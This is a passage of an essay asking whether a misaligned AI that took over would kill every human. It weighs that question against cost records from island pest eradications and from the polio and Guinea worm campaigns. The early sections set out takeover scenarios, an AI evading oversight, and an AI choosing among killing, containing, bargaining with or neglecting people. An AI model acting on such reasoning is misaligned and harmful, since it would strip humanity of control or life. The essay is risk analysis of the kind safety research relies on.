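# Would a misaligned AI bother to eliminate humanity? What eradication campaigns show about cost

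## The question, the options and the claim to be tested

Researchers who study AI risk disagree about what would happen to people if AI systems took power from them. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that if anyone uses anything like today's methods to build AI far more capable than people, the expected outcome is human extinction. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer, 2025), published in *Scientific American*, argues that simple arithmetic shows extinction to be harder to bring about than many people believe. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, predicts a great many deaths if AI takes over, but puts the chance of literal extinction at only about one in four.

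One sceptical argument draws on pest control and public health. Eradication means reducing a disease to zero everywhere, or a pest to zero in a whole closed area such as an island. Eradication campaigns usually spend far more on each of the last animals or cases than on each of the first, as the teams that cleared goats from islands in the Galápagos found. Some people infer that an AI that had taken power would likewise need far more resources to kill each of the last humans, and so would not bother to kill everyone.

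Forecasters often make a related argument, that killing nearly everyone would be very difficult. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, a short essay from the volunteer-run site AISafety.info, quotes a participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise on threats to humanity. The participant thought this was perhaps the most common argument made there against extinction by AI. It concerns whether an AI could kill nearly everyone, whereas the inference from eradication concerns whether it would choose to. The second argument is more interesting because it might hold even for an AI that was fully able to kill everyone.

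### Takeover, extinction and loss of power

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend and would reject. An AI takeover happens when misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power, against human wishes. Redwood Research's definition of takeover excludes cases where the AI gets its power by paying or trading for it and then largely keeps its side of the deals.

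Takeover is the most extreme form of what policy documents call loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) defines this as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In the passive scenarios that *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes, people hand important decisions to AI systems because their competitors are doing so or because they trust the results. In active scenarios, the systems circumvent or oppose human oversight. The argument from eradication starts after active loss of control has ended in takeover.

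Extinction means the death of every human being, whether or not anything intended it. Total elimination means the deliberate killing of every human being. Extinction could therefore happen without any attempt at total elimination, and much of what follows depends on this distinction.

Writers also define extinction differently. Redwood Research counts it only if everyone dies within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. The forecasting tournament counted any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors. An argument from eradication costs should be strongest for the last few thousand people, but an AI could cause extinction in the tournament's sense without killing them.

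Humanity could survive and the outcome could still be very bad. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that an irreversible loss of control need not end in extinction, and that the alternatives range from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity, locked in indefinitely. Public debate tends to blur this distinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) points out that some people who give odds of "doom" mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Evidence that some humans would survive addresses only the first meaning.

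The main assessments suggest that no AI system of late 2026 could carry out a takeover. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the capabilities that would enable loss of control, but showed early signs of them. A system would have to evade oversight, carry out long plans and block countermeasures in combination. Some of the evidence for that judgement is now dated. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents reliably failed at longer tasks, but the *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, describes agents rebuilding complex programs without seeing the source code, work that would take people weeks. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also for METR, agreed with Anthropic that the risk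 of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They relied much less on safeguards or alignment training, and thought Anthropic's report could not confidently rule out misalignment. Limited capabilities provide less assurance as models improve, and two weeks later METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automating AI research. Testing present systems therefore cannot settle what a future AI would do with people after a takeover.

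### The claim, premise by premise

An AI might kill people for two quite different sorts of reason. A reason is instrumental if killing is a means to something else, such as winning a conflict or keeping power afterwards. It is terminal if the AI wants people dead for its own sake, as an end. The argument from eradication concerns instrumental reasons only, since an AI that valued the last death in itself might pay almost any price for it. In full, the argument runs:

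1. In eradication campaigns, the last individuals cost the most to remove.
2. The same would hold for humans.
3. A few scattered survivors would threaten an AI very little.
4. An AI acting for instrumental reasons stops killing when the marginal cost exceeds the marginal gain.
5. So such an AI would not kill everyone.

Suppose *n* people are left. The marginal cost, *c(n)*, is the cost of removing one more person, and the marginal gain, *g(n)*, is what the AI gets from that removal. Premises 1 and 2 together amount to the claim that *c(n)* rises as *n* falls, and premise 3 implies that *g(n)* ends up small. Under premise 4, the AI stops at the first *n* for which *c(n)* exceeds *g(n)*.

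As written, the argument has a gap. The conclusion follows only if cost exceeds gain while somebody is still alive, and rising cost does not guarantee that. The last removal could cost a thousand times as much as the first and still take only a small share of the resources of an AI that controls a planet's industry. Premise 1 compares late costs with early ones, but premise 4 requires a comparison of late costs with late gains. Counting gains one person at a time may also miss a gain that comes only with the last removal, which is that the AI no longer has to spend resources guarding against survivors.

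The premises also rest on very different sorts of evidence. Premise 1 rests on the budgets of conservation agencies and health programmes, which anyone can check to see what it cost to eliminate the last animals and the last cases.

There are no cost records for premise 2, so the evidence has to come from working out why costs rose in the recorded campaigns and whether the same causes would be present for a misaligned AI. If the last animals were expensive to remove because a small crew with a fixed budget had to keep working for years, the cost partly reflects the crew's limits. We could infer little from it about an actor with vastly more labour.

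Premise 3 depends on what survivors could do, and we have only arguments about that. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* reports forecasters' view that people in remote and harsh places would pose no threat unless they started to rebuild civilisation. In the essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) argues that a humanity that has built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real rival to the first. That is a good reason for an AI not to leave an industrial civilisation unwatched. It is a much weaker reason to eliminate a few thousand people with no chip factories, so premise 3 looks more secure the smaller and poorer the surviving group is.

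But premises 2 and 3 are in tension. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, argued that killing most people to prevail in a conflict is most plausible for a weak AI, and that a very powerful one could make humanity's threat negligible using a trivial share of its resources. If so, the AI that could most safely ignore survivors is also the one that the cost of killing them would deter least. An AI for which that cost is a serious burden has more to fear from the people it leaves alive. The argument needs a case in which the cost is high enough to deter the AI and the threat is low enough to ignore, and it is not obvious how wide that range is.

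Premise 4 is partly economics and partly a guess about motives. The theory of when to stop an eradication campaign is well developed, and it can show whether "stop when the next one costs more than it brings" is the right rule. On motives, Redwood Research sees a low but not negligible chance that an AI would actively want people dead. It suggests this could happen because humans figure heavily in training, so a misaligned system might end up with preferences specifically about them. The essay also allows that an AI might be irrational, make mistakes, or fail to get round to very small priorities. It raises these possibilities to explain how an AI that cared slightly about people could still let them die, but they are equally reasons to doubt any neat prediction of where an AI would stop killing.

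### Five courses open to an AI in power

A misaligned AI would have at least five options to compare, although asking whether it "would bother" suggests only two, killing everyone or leaving everyone alone. The options differ in how many resources they require, when those resources are needed, and who survives.

The argument from eradication is meant to rule out *total elimination*. Only this option has a finishing cost, which is the total cost of going from a few remaining individuals to none, including checking that none are left. After that, the AI would have no survivors to worry about.

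Under *partial harm*, the AI kills or disables enough people to end resistance, and then stops. Redwood Research thinks the takeover itself could kill most of humanity or almost no one, and that more deaths are likely if the AI is weaker and has more trouble securing its position. But an AI can also have a reason to kill fewer people, since this may help it keep human allies for a time.

*Containment* leaves people alive but watched, and unable to threaten the AI. It replaces the finishing cost with a holding cost, which recurs every year for as long as the people survive. Soares expects containment to be the harder option because people would try to subvert the monitoring, and he asks why an AI would leave clever antagonists in place. One reply to his essay argues that the holding cost would be very low, because even several AI guards per person would use few resources compared with feeding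 that person.

In *bargaining*, the AI gives people something, perhaps safety or a share of resources, in return for something it wants. People must have something to offer, or another party must be willing to offer something on their behalf. Before a takeover, people may have a lot to offer, since their cooperation can spare the AI a risky fight. Afterwards they have much less, and Soares argues that a sufficiently capable AI would rather use a person's matter to build a better trading partner.

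In the fifth course, *neglect*, the AI makes no effort to attack people or protect them. Whether they survive depends on the side effects of whatever else it does.

An AI could also follow several of these options in turn, such as partial harm during the takeover, containment while its position was still fragile, and neglect once it was secure. Even if all its premises hold, the argument from eradication rules out only total elimination. It does not help to choose among the other four options, some of which end with very few people alive.

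### Why "it would not hunt everyone down" does not mean "people would survive"

The most common mistake in this debate is to infer the second of these statements from the first. People who drain a marsh to grow wheat are not hostile to frogs and would not pay to find the last one, but draining the marsh still kills the frogs.

*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* replies to the forecasters that an AI might not go out of its way to target remote populations, but those populations would still have to live with the side effects of its activity. A misaligned AI in uncontested control could expand its industry exponentially, and if that expansion reached the limits of the solar system, it would leave no refuge for people the AI had merely overlooked. Soares gives the starkest version of this argument, in which an AI takes the sun's energy for its own use and freezes life on Earth without having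 to target it.

Redwood Research separates deaths that are side effects of an AI's activity from killing that helps an AI to win or keep power and from killing that it wants for its own sake. This matters because the cost record bears on deliberate killing and hardly at all on side effects. An eradication team has to spend money specifically on removing the last goat, but an AI whose industry made the planet uninhabitable would spend nothing extra to kill the last human, however remote. Its expense would come from slowing down or building shelters so that people could live.

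An AI can therefore cause human extinction through neglect, without deciding to kill anyone. This happens most easily when the AI is indifferent to people, the same attitude that makes "it would not bother" sound reassuring. Redwood Research expects that an AI with effectively all power and no motive to keep people alive would end up killing everyone, probably through industrial expansion. In the same essay, it estimates that sparing them would take very little of the AI's resources, so even a faint preference for human survival might prevent this kind of death. Soares doubts that developers could instil even a faint preference, and considers the task almost as hard as solving alignment altogether.

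## What the last animals cost in island eradication campaigns

Conservation records support premise 1, that the last individuals cost the most to remove. They also show that finishing a campaign need not be very expensive, even when the last animal is. The fullest accounts come from Project Isabela, which the Galápagos National Park and the Charles Darwin Foundation launched in 1997 to clear goats, pigs and donkeys from several islands. The teams tracked the cost of each activity, including salaries, management and transport, so their totals are close to the full cost.

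### The goats of Santiago

Clearing feral goats from Santiago Island cost about US$6.1 million over just under four and a half years, according to Cruz, Carrion and colleagues (2009) in *Bio-Economics of Large-Scale Eradication of Feral Goats From Santiago Island, Galápagos*. The last 1,000 goats cost $2.0 million of that, and the team spent a further $467,064 on monitoring to confirm none were left. Carrion, Donlan and colleagues (2011), in *Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands*, report that the campaign removed 79,579 goats in total and that the last 1,000 took a year and a half.

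The first 78,579 goats therefore cost about $4.1 million, or $52 each, while the last 1,000 cost $2.0 million, or $2,000 each. About 1.3% of the animals accounted for a third of the spending. Within those averages, Carrion and colleagues' marginal cost curve shows that most goats cost between $10 and $100 to remove and the final ones more than $10,000. Fewer than 200 goats can have cost that much, because 200 at $10,000 each would have used up the whole $2.0 million.

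Although the marginal cost per goat rose more than a hundredfold, the total rose much less. The project had already spent $4.1 million when 1,000 goats remained, and removing the rest cost half that amount, or about 60% of it with monitoring included. Linda Cayot of the Galápagos Conservancy gave a less favourable ratio in Modern Farmer's *Exterminating the Goats of Galapagos*, where she said that the last 5% took the same effort as the first 95%. By that ratio, finishing doubles the total cost, which is still a far smaller increase than the cost per goat suggests.

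The project spent $4.1 million in roughly the first three years and $2.0 million in the last year and a half, or between $1.3 million and $1.4 million a year in both periods. The cost per goat rose because the project kept paying for people and equipment at about the same rate while they found fewer goats.

### Why the cost per animal rises

Most of this follows from search time. If hunters find goats at a rate proportional to the number left, then each time that number halves, the next goat takes twice as long to find. With *n* goats left, we can write the marginal cost as

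*c(n)* = *a* + *b/n*,

where *a* is the cost of dealing with a goat once hunters have found it, and *b/n* is the cost of finding it. Removing all *N* goats then costs *aN* + *b*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*). The sum in brackets grows very slowly. It is about 7.5 for 1,000 goats and only 11.9 for 79,579.

The two Santiago totals, $4.1 million and $2.0 million, fit this formula if *a* is about $38 and *b* about $262,000. The first goat would then have cost $41 and the last one $262,000, and only the final 26 would have cost more than $10,000 each. That agrees with the published curve. The individual figures are illustrative, since the formula ignores breeding and changes of method. But they show that the cost per goat can rise more than six-thousandfold while the whole last stage costs half as much as everything before it.

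Animals also learn, which makes the real curve steeper. Carrion and colleagues describe goats that quickly became wary and hid in bushes, caves and lava tunnels. Cruz, Donlan and colleagues (2005), in *Conservation action in the Galapagos*, report that pigs on Santiago ate 57% of the poisoned baits in the late 1980s but only 15% between 1995 and 1998. The survivors had apparently learned to detect the poison, although some pigs also vomited it up before it could kill them.

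Rough ground has a similar effect, because teams clear the easy places first. In 2016, trappers on the Japanese island of Amami-Oshima found one of the last groups of mongooses on a roadside slope. According to a booklet from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, nets put up to stop falling rocks got in the way of the traps and the dogs.

Finally, the team never knows *n*. Hunters shot their last pig on Santiago in April 2000, but baits killed another in October, during the seventh monitoring trip. A team has to keep searching after the last animal is dead because it cannot yet tell that none are left.

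### Isabela, where the work became cheaper

After Santiago, the project concentrated on Isabela, the largest island in the archipelago, and removed 62,818 goats in two years for $4.1 million. Experts at a 1997 workshop had expected the northern part alone to take four years and cost $8.5 million. Carrion and colleagues put the cost at $9 a hectare, compared with $110 on Santiago. They attribute the lower cost to helicopters, which replaced most of the hunting on foot, and to staff who by then had the skills and equipment and knew how to deal with the bureaucracy.

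The figures per hectare exaggerate the improvement. Isabela is nearly eight times the size of Santiago and had far fewer goats per hectare. The cost per goat fell only from $81 on Santiago to $65 on Isabela. The cost per hectare tends to fall as the area grows anyway. *The large‐scale removal of mammalian invasive alien species in Northern Europe* found this pattern in 51 eradications, 11 of them large-scale and the rest on small islands.

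The team also cleared only the north of the island, leaving some 20 to 30 goats in the south, according to Galápagos Conservancy's *Project Isabela*. Later work there removed 50 goats and 125 donkeys for $318,000, or about $1,800 an animal, and a small group of goats still survived. The $9 a hectare excludes that spending. Experience and better equipment did make the work cheaper, so the cost curve depends on the hunters as well as the goats. But the true saving was well short of twelvefold.

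### When animals come back

Carrion and colleagues count nine times since 2000 that people put goats back on islands the park had cleared. Fishermen and boat crews released some for food and others to protest against the park, which regulates fishing. Removing the new goats cost $266,598 in the seven cases with cost figures, an average of about $38,000. In one case, somebody released six goats on Santiago in 2009. Finding and removing them cost $32,393, or about $5,400 a goat, including a period of monitoring beforehand.

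The total cost is only about 2% of the $12 million that Carrion and colleagues report for goat removal across the archipelago. They still consider reintroduction a serious threat, and say that eradication is not worth paying for where that risk is substantial. The park responded by reducing goat numbers on all the islands, so that nobody would have a nearby supply of goats to reintroduce.

A single new arrival can cost much more than this. In August 2022, conservation workers found one male stoat on Chalky Island, a two-square-mile sanctuary in New Zealand. Catching it took eight months and nearly NZ$500,000 (about US$300,000), CTV News reported. Officials said the expense was justified because the stoat threatened the kākāpō, a flightless parrot with fewer than 250 birds left in the wild, and because leaving the stoat there could have cost millions. They were comparing the cost of removing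 the last animal with the damage it could do, as premise 4 requires.

### Mongooses, pigs, stoats and mice

Amami-Oshima has the best yearly record of rising effort. Around 30 mongooses were released there in 1979 to control venomous snakes, and by 2000 there were perhaps 10,000. The Japanese environment ministry's yearly report on the campaign, *平成28年度奄美大島におけるマングース防除事業の実施結果及び29年度計画について* (2017), measures effort in trap-days (one trap set for one day). In financial year 2005, traps caught 2,591 mongooses in 630,822 trap-days, or about one for every 243. In 2016, they caught 27 in 2,671,356 trap-days, or about one for every 99,000.

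The cost of catching each mongoose on Amami-Oshima rose as the campaign went on. The government at first paid a bounty of 2,200 yen a head, according to PINA's *Government and communities unite to eradicate mongoose from Amami-Oshima* (2026). By 2011 each capture cost 650,000 yen, according to *Evaluating the "recovery level" of endangered species without prior information before alien invasion* (Watari, Nishijima and colleagues, 2013), which cites the ministry. If a trap-day cost the same in 2016 as in 2011, each mongoose caught in 2016 cost around 8 million yen. PINA puts the cost of the whole programme at about 3.6 billion yen for more than 32,000 animals, an average of roughly 110,000 yen each.

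A Japanese government spending review assessed the project by its cost per mongoose, a mistake that the argument from eradication can also lead to. The Mammal Society of Japan objected in *環境省行政事業レビューにおける「特定外来生物防除等推進事業」の評価結果について* (2012) that this was the wrong measure. It wanted the review to consider whether eradication was becoming more likely and native species were recovering, and pointed out that keeping mongooses scarce would require a great deal of money and labour for ever.

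The campaign continued and caught its last mongoose in April 2018. It then kept up the same effort until March 2024 without catching another. Japan's Ministry of the Environment issued its *Declaration of the Eradication of the Small Indian Mongoose* (2024) that September, after two statistical models gave probabilities of 98.9% and 99.7% that the eradication had succeeded. The spending over those six years is part of the cost of finishing the campaign, although cost per animal is meaningless for that period because there were none left to catch.

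The most recent large success is on Kangaroo Island in South Australia, which officials declared free of feral pigs in June 2026. *Kangaroo Island declared feral pig free*, from the state's primary industries department (PIRSA), gives a total of 878 pigs and A$7.5 million in funding, or about A$8,500 a pig. The average is so high partly because bushfires had killed around 90% of the island's 5,000 to 10,000 pigs before the programme began, so in effect it paid only for removing the last and most expensive ones.

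Even within that stretch, the last few pigs were especially expensive. By early May 2023, governments had committed about A$4.7 million, 872 pigs were dead and perhaps five were left (South Australian Hansard 2023). In June, parliament heard that the team had killed what it believed were the last two (South Australian Hansard 2023). The team then removed three more in March 2024 and spent two further years checking with more than 350 cameras. Roughly A$2.8 million of the funding came after the first 872 pigs, to deal with the last six and confirm that there were no others. This is about 60% of the earlier sum, similar to the proportion on Santiago, though the figures come from funding announcements rather than accounts of what the team spent and when.

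A campaign against stoats in Orkney, off the north coast of Scotland, may turn out worse. The partners had spent £7.48 million by June 2024, and their best estimate for the whole job was £15.67 million by the end of 2029, according to NatureScot's *Freedom of Information Request* (2024). They therefore expected to spend another £8.19 million, which would include two years of monitoring after the last stoat was removed. The RSPB, a bird conservation charity and one of the partners, says the project has removed more than 8,500 stoats in six years. Some of the remaining money was for bulk removal, so not all of it counts as the cost of finishing.

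In 2021, the RSPB tried to remove every mouse from Gough Island in the South Atlantic. The project cost more than £9 million (*Gough Island Mice Still At Large*, Science Times, 2021). A camera later filmed a live mouse, and an RSPB official told BBC News that there were likely to be more (*Heartbreak over 'failed' bid to remove Gough Island's mice*).

In a campaign of this kind, the team treats the whole island at once and pays nearly the full price before it can know whether any animal has survived. The last mouse costs no more to remove than the first if the operation works, but the team may have to pay for the whole thing again if a single breeding pair survives. Premise 1 is therefore true of campaigns that remove animals one by one, but less true of eradication in general.

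### Missing failures

Most published costs come from finished campaigns, which probably makes finishing look cheaper than it is. A project that runs out of money with 50 goats left has no finishing cost to report. Cost records are incomplete even for successful campaigns. For example, Carrion and colleagues could find no costs for the earlier goat eradications in the Galápagos.

The failure rate of eradication campaigns is unclear. *Globally important islands where eradicating invasive mammals will benefit highly threatened vertebrates* gives an average success rate of 85% for more than 1,200 attempts to clear mammals from islands. But the ecologist Corey Bradshaw, who built an early cost model for the Kangaroo Island programme, writes in ConservationBytes' *World’s largest successful island-wide eradication of invasive pigs* (2026) that most eradication programmes fail. The two claims may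 rest on different counts. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration tool* explains that the main global database draws on published reports and on what experts tell its compilers, so it could easily miss attempts that managers quietly abandoned.

If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, failures add about 18% to the average cost of a success when 85% of attempts succeed, and triple it when only a third do. Managers also choose which islands to attempt, and presumably favour those where they expect to succeed, so even an accurate success rate would overstate the chance of success in harder places.

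Some failures, however, had little to do with the last animals. *Feral goat eradications on islands* lists failure to detect the last goats as one of three main causes, alongside too little political will and unsuitable methods. On Santiago, hunters pursued pigs from 1968 to 1985 with no sign that the population was shrinking, because the effort was small and nobody coordinated it. A better organised campaign began in 1998, divided the island into blocks, cut trails through the dense vegetation, and removed the last pigs within about two and a half years.

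## What the last cases cost in disease eradication

The last stage of a disease campaign can take a far larger share of the spending than it did on the islands. On Santiago, the last stage added about 60% to the cost. The polio campaign has spent roughly five times as much since cases fell by 99% as it did before, and the wild virus still circulates in two countries.

### Polio after the first 99%

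Polio is a virus that spreads through contaminated food and water and can permanently paralyse children. The World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization, resolved to eradicate it in 1988, when there were about 1,000 cases of paralysis a day. By 2003 there were fewer than four a day, and the number of countries where the disease was endemic had fallen from 125 to six, according to Miller, Barrett and Henderson in *Control and Eradication*.

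The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership that includes WHO, UNICEF and the Gates Foundation, first aimed to eradicate polio by 2000. Miller and colleagues put spending from 1988 to 2004 at more than $3 billion. The United States has given $4.5 billion, or 22.6% of all funding since 1988, according to Health Policy Watch's *Polio Eradication Imperiled by $2.3 Billion Funding Gap*. That implies a total of about $20 billion, so around $17 billion came after 2004, when cases had already fallen by more than 99%. Adjusting for inflation would reduce the ratio, but it would still be far above the 60% on Santiago.

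GPEI has repeatedly postponed its end date. In October 2024, it extended its timetable from 2026 to 2029 and raised its budget for the period from $4.8 billion to $6.9 billion. The total rose because the work would take three more years, while the average annual budget fell from about $960 million to about $860 million.

Wild polio cases have gone up and down without reaching zero. Harris (2026), writing for a Rotary club in Tucson, reports 30 cases in 2022, 12 in 2023, 99 in 2024 and 52 in 2025. In October 2025, when that year's count stood at 36, GPEI said its budget would fall by 30% in 2026, largely because the United States and other rich countries were cutting foreign aid (Arab News, *Ending polio still possible as funding cut by 30 percent*, 2025).

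By the end of March 2026, Afghanistan and Pakistan had reported one polio case each (WHO EMRO, *WHO EMR Polio Bulletin Issue No.1434, Week 12*, 2026), and the year looked like the best yet. By 23 October, Afghanistan alone had 42 (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026), and on 1 December *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026* (Herriman, 2026) brought the two countries' total to at least 53, already more than in all of 2025. In May, WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* still gave 2026 as the target for stopping transmission of the wild virus, but that now looks out of reach.

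GPEI had warned that an 18% cut to its work in the two countries could stall or reverse progress there. Afghan health authorities attribute the rise to the return of large numbers of refugees from Pakistan. We cannot determine from the case counts alone how much the cut contributed to the rise.

### Why cost per case misleads

Dividing GPEI's average yearly budget by the number of wild polio cases gives $72 million a case in 2023 and $8.7 million in 2024. The cost per case fell because cases rose about eightfold, so the drop doesn't mean the campaign became more efficient.

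The calculation goes wrong because most of the money protects children who do not have polio. GPEI planned to vaccinate nearly 370 million children a year. Dividing the whole budget by that number gives about $2.30 a child, though the budget also pays for surveillance and outbreak response. Only about a third of the money goes to Afghanistan and Pakistan, where the wild polio cases are.

If vaccination stopped, polio would return. WHO estimates that without sustained funding it could paralyse 200,000 children a year within a decade, according to Global Health NOW's *UK Cuts Imperil Polio Eradication*. Preventing that many cases for $860 million would cost about $4,300 per case. WHO has an interest in the funding, but its estimate is well below the roughly 365,000 cases in 1988.

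In 2004, leaders in the Nigerian state of Kano pulled out of a national polio vaccination drive, claiming that the vaccine contained the AIDS virus and sterility drugs. Polio then spread to nine countries that had been free of it. Miller and colleagues report that stopping it took special vaccination programmes across an area with more than 300 million people.

Most of the polio budget is therefore a holding cost. Governments and donors would have to pay much of it even if they gave up on eradication and settled for control, which means continuing work to keep the disease at a low level. The same is true of much of the $17 billion spent since 2004. The extra cost of reaching zero cases is the amount eradication requires beyond good control, and the yearly budget doesn't show that amount separately.

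### Infections without symptoms

GPEI has to vaccinate on this scale because health workers cannot tell who is carrying the virus. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the 52 cases in 2025 imply roughly 10,000 infections.

WHO EMRO counted 741 sewage samples containing wild poliovirus in 2025, the same number that Health Policy Watch gives for 2024, although the number of paralysed children had nearly halved. The comparison is rough because the count also depends on where and how often laboratories take samples, but it suggests that the fall in cases overstated progress.

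Pakistan planned to offer the vaccine to more than 45 million children under five in one week of December 2026, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 10th polio case of 2026* (2026). That is about four million for each case reported there that year. The effort depends on how many children could catch polio and hardly at all on how many have it, so spending stays fairly level as cases fall, as it did on Santiago.

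Surveillance can also miss poliovirus for years. In May 2004, Sudan discovered polio more than three years after its last reported case. Laboratory studies showed that one type of wild virus had circulated undetected for over three years and another for nearly five, although the standard measures of surveillance quality had looked satisfactory.

The cheap oral vaccine can also cause outbreaks. It contains weakened live virus, which vaccinated children excrete. This can immunise other people, which helps in places that health workers struggle to reach. But where many children are unvaccinated, the virus can spread among them and mutate until it causes paralysis again. Arab News reported 149 cases of this vaccine-derived polio by October 2025, about four times the number of wild cases. GPEI would still have to stop these outbreaks if the wild virus disappeared.

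Withdrawing the oral vaccine is itself risky. Miller and colleagues cite an early WHO model in which the chance of an outbreak within two years of withdrawal was more than 60%. They also worried about people with certain immune disorders, who can excrete vaccine virus for years without symptoms. No known treatment stopped this, and they considered it an almost insurmountable obstacle to eradication.

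### Smallpox, where health workers could see every case

WHO's intensified campaign against smallpox began in 1967 and reached the last natural case in October 1977. It cost $298 million, and the countries that still had the disease paid about two-thirds of that. US consumer prices have risen roughly five- to tenfold since those years, so the campaign would cost between $1.5 billion and $3 billion today. That is less than half of what the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) budgeted for 2022 to 2029 alone.

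Everyone who caught smallpox developed a rash that was easy to recognise, and no animal carried the virus. The vaccine survived heat, and a single dose protected a person for at least five to ten years. The disease also spread slowly enough for health workers to stop an outbreak by isolating patients and vaccinating people nearby. They could therefore concentrate on places that still had cases, whereas polio teams have to keep vaccinating children wherever the virus might return.

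The $298 million figure for eradicating smallpox excludes earlier work, including the vaccination that stopped transmission in some 30 countries between 1959 and 1967. India's own programme, which began in 1959, failed largely for administrative reasons. Poor management made a feasible eradication look impossible, as it did in the early pig hunts on Santiago.

### Guinea worm and its animal hosts

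Guinea worm has also been hard to eradicate, even though its victims are easy to spot. People catch it by drinking water that contains infected water fleas, and about a year later a worm roughly a metre long emerges through the skin. There is no vaccine or medicine, so health workers rely on filters, water treatment, and keeping patients out of ponds, where the worm would release its larvae.

The Guinea worm campaign cut human cases from an estimated 3.5 million in 1986 to 15 in 2024, according to Hopkins, Weiss and colleagues in *Progress Toward Eradication of Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease)*. The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026) reports a record low of 10 cases in 2025. The centre, a charity founded by former US president Jimmy Carter, leads the campaign. It knew of one human case in the first five months of 2026.

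But Guinea worm also infects animals. Since 2012, infected dogs have kept the parasite circulating by contaminating water, and researchers have also found it in baboons in Ethiopia and small wild carnivores in South Sudan. The Carter Center (2026) counted 694 infections in 2025, of which 10 were in people and 684 in animals. Cameroon had 445 of the total. In 2023, WHO changed its definition of eradication to require three years without the worm in people or animals, so the animal infections must also fall to zero.

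Animals can also carry the worm back into places that had eliminated it. Cameroon had no reported cases after 1997, and WHO certified it free of the disease in 2007. The worm returned from Chad in 2019, and in April 2026 WHO declared it endemic in Cameroon again. Infections there fell by 65% in the first four months of 2026 compared with a year earlier. But in November, Alwihda Info's *Tchad : ver de Guinée au Moyen-Chari* (2026) reported a new rise in animal infections in one province of Chad after several years of decline.

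Searching takes up much of the effort at this stage. In 2025, national programmes investigated more than a million rumours of Guinea worm, over 1,400 for every infection they confirmed. The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #331* (2026) describes the response to the single human case of early 2026, in Ethiopia. A team visited 3,286 households, interviewed 13,056 people and checked more than 1,100 dogs and cats, without finding another infection. This work is part of finishing an eradication, as were the six years of empty traps on Amami-Oshima. WHO acknowledges in *Dracunculiasis eradication* (2026) that eradication has been more complex and taken longer than anyone expected.

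An animal host can even make eradication impossible. The Rockefeller Foundation set out in 1915 to eradicate yellow fever, and by 1928 transmission in the Americas seemed to have stopped. Cases then reappeared, and by 1932 it was clear that the disease persisted outside the human population and could keep returning.

### Malaria and the return to control

WHO's malaria campaign, which began in 1955 and relied mainly on spraying houses with the insecticide DDT, is the most expensive of the abandoned attempts. It cost more than $2 billion, nearly seven times as much as the smallpox campaign, before WHO gave up the goal of worldwide eradication in 1969 and countries went back to control. Miller and colleagues attribute the failure to replacing a fairly sophisticated science of malaria control with one simple technology. As with abandoned island projects, there is no record of what finishing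 would have cost.

### The places that are hardest to govern

These campaigns support premise 1, but also show that the number of cases left is a poor guide to the cost of eliminating them. In 2023 there were 12 cases of wild polio and 14 human cases of Guinea worm, and three years later neither campaign had finished. The cost depends much more on whether infections are visible, whether the disease has a refuge, and whether health workers can reach the places where it survives.

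Miller and colleagues call eradication a "weakest-link" good, because the country that does the least determines whether the whole world succeeds. For polio, the weak links are now areas within countries, and GPEI names five in Pakistan and two in Afghanistan that drive transmission. Afghanistan's government has ended door-to-door vaccination and allows vaccination only at mosques and village centres. In Pakistan, militants attack vaccination teams, and many parents distrust them, partly because the CIA ran a fake vaccination campaign there in 2011 while looking for Osama bin Laden. More than half of the Pakistani children who developed polio in 2024 had received no vaccine. A larger budget would do little for such children unless the teams could also reach them and persuade their parents.

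Sudan has not detected a case of Guinea worm since 2002 and has never found an infected animal, but Hopkins and colleagues explain that it still lacks WHO certification because of insecurity, which has held up the checking.

Mali has eliminated trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness, as a public health problem, even in parts of its Mopti and Segou regions made insecure by conflict. The Carter Center credits strong national leadership and help from several charities. But that standard allows some trachoma to remain, while eradicating Guinea worm requires reaching zero infections. Guinea worm still infected 17 animals in Mali in 2025, and it persists in districts of the same two regions.

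## When it pays to finish an eradication and when to stop

Finishing an eradication can cost less than settling for control, even if each treatment becomes more expensive near the end. *Financial and Economic Costs of the Elimination and Eradication of Onchocerciasis* projects the cost of fighting river blindness, a parasitic infection spread by blackflies, in Africa from 2013 to 2045. Under eradication, the cost of each treatment would fall from $2.50 to $1.50 by 2030 and then climb to $3.90, whereas under control it would fall to $0.90. Yet eradication would cost $2.7 billion in total, compared with $4.3 billion for control, because it would allow health workers to stop treating people.

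Someone who looked only at the cost per treatment might give up on eradication in 2030, and would then have to pay for treatment every year. Premise 4 of the argument from eradication can lead to the same mistake, because it leaves out the resources the AI would have to keep using to deal with the people still alive.

### Control, local elimination and eradication

In *Eradication versus control*, the economist Barrett places the goal of local elimination between control and eradication. Local elimination means controlling a disease tightly enough to prevent an epidemic in a particular area. Eradication requires local elimination everywhere at once.

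A country that has eliminated measles still has to vaccinate children, because travellers can bring the virus back. Once a disease is gone from the whole world, vaccination can stop. Barrett calls the money saved and the illness avoided a dividend on the investment in eradication.

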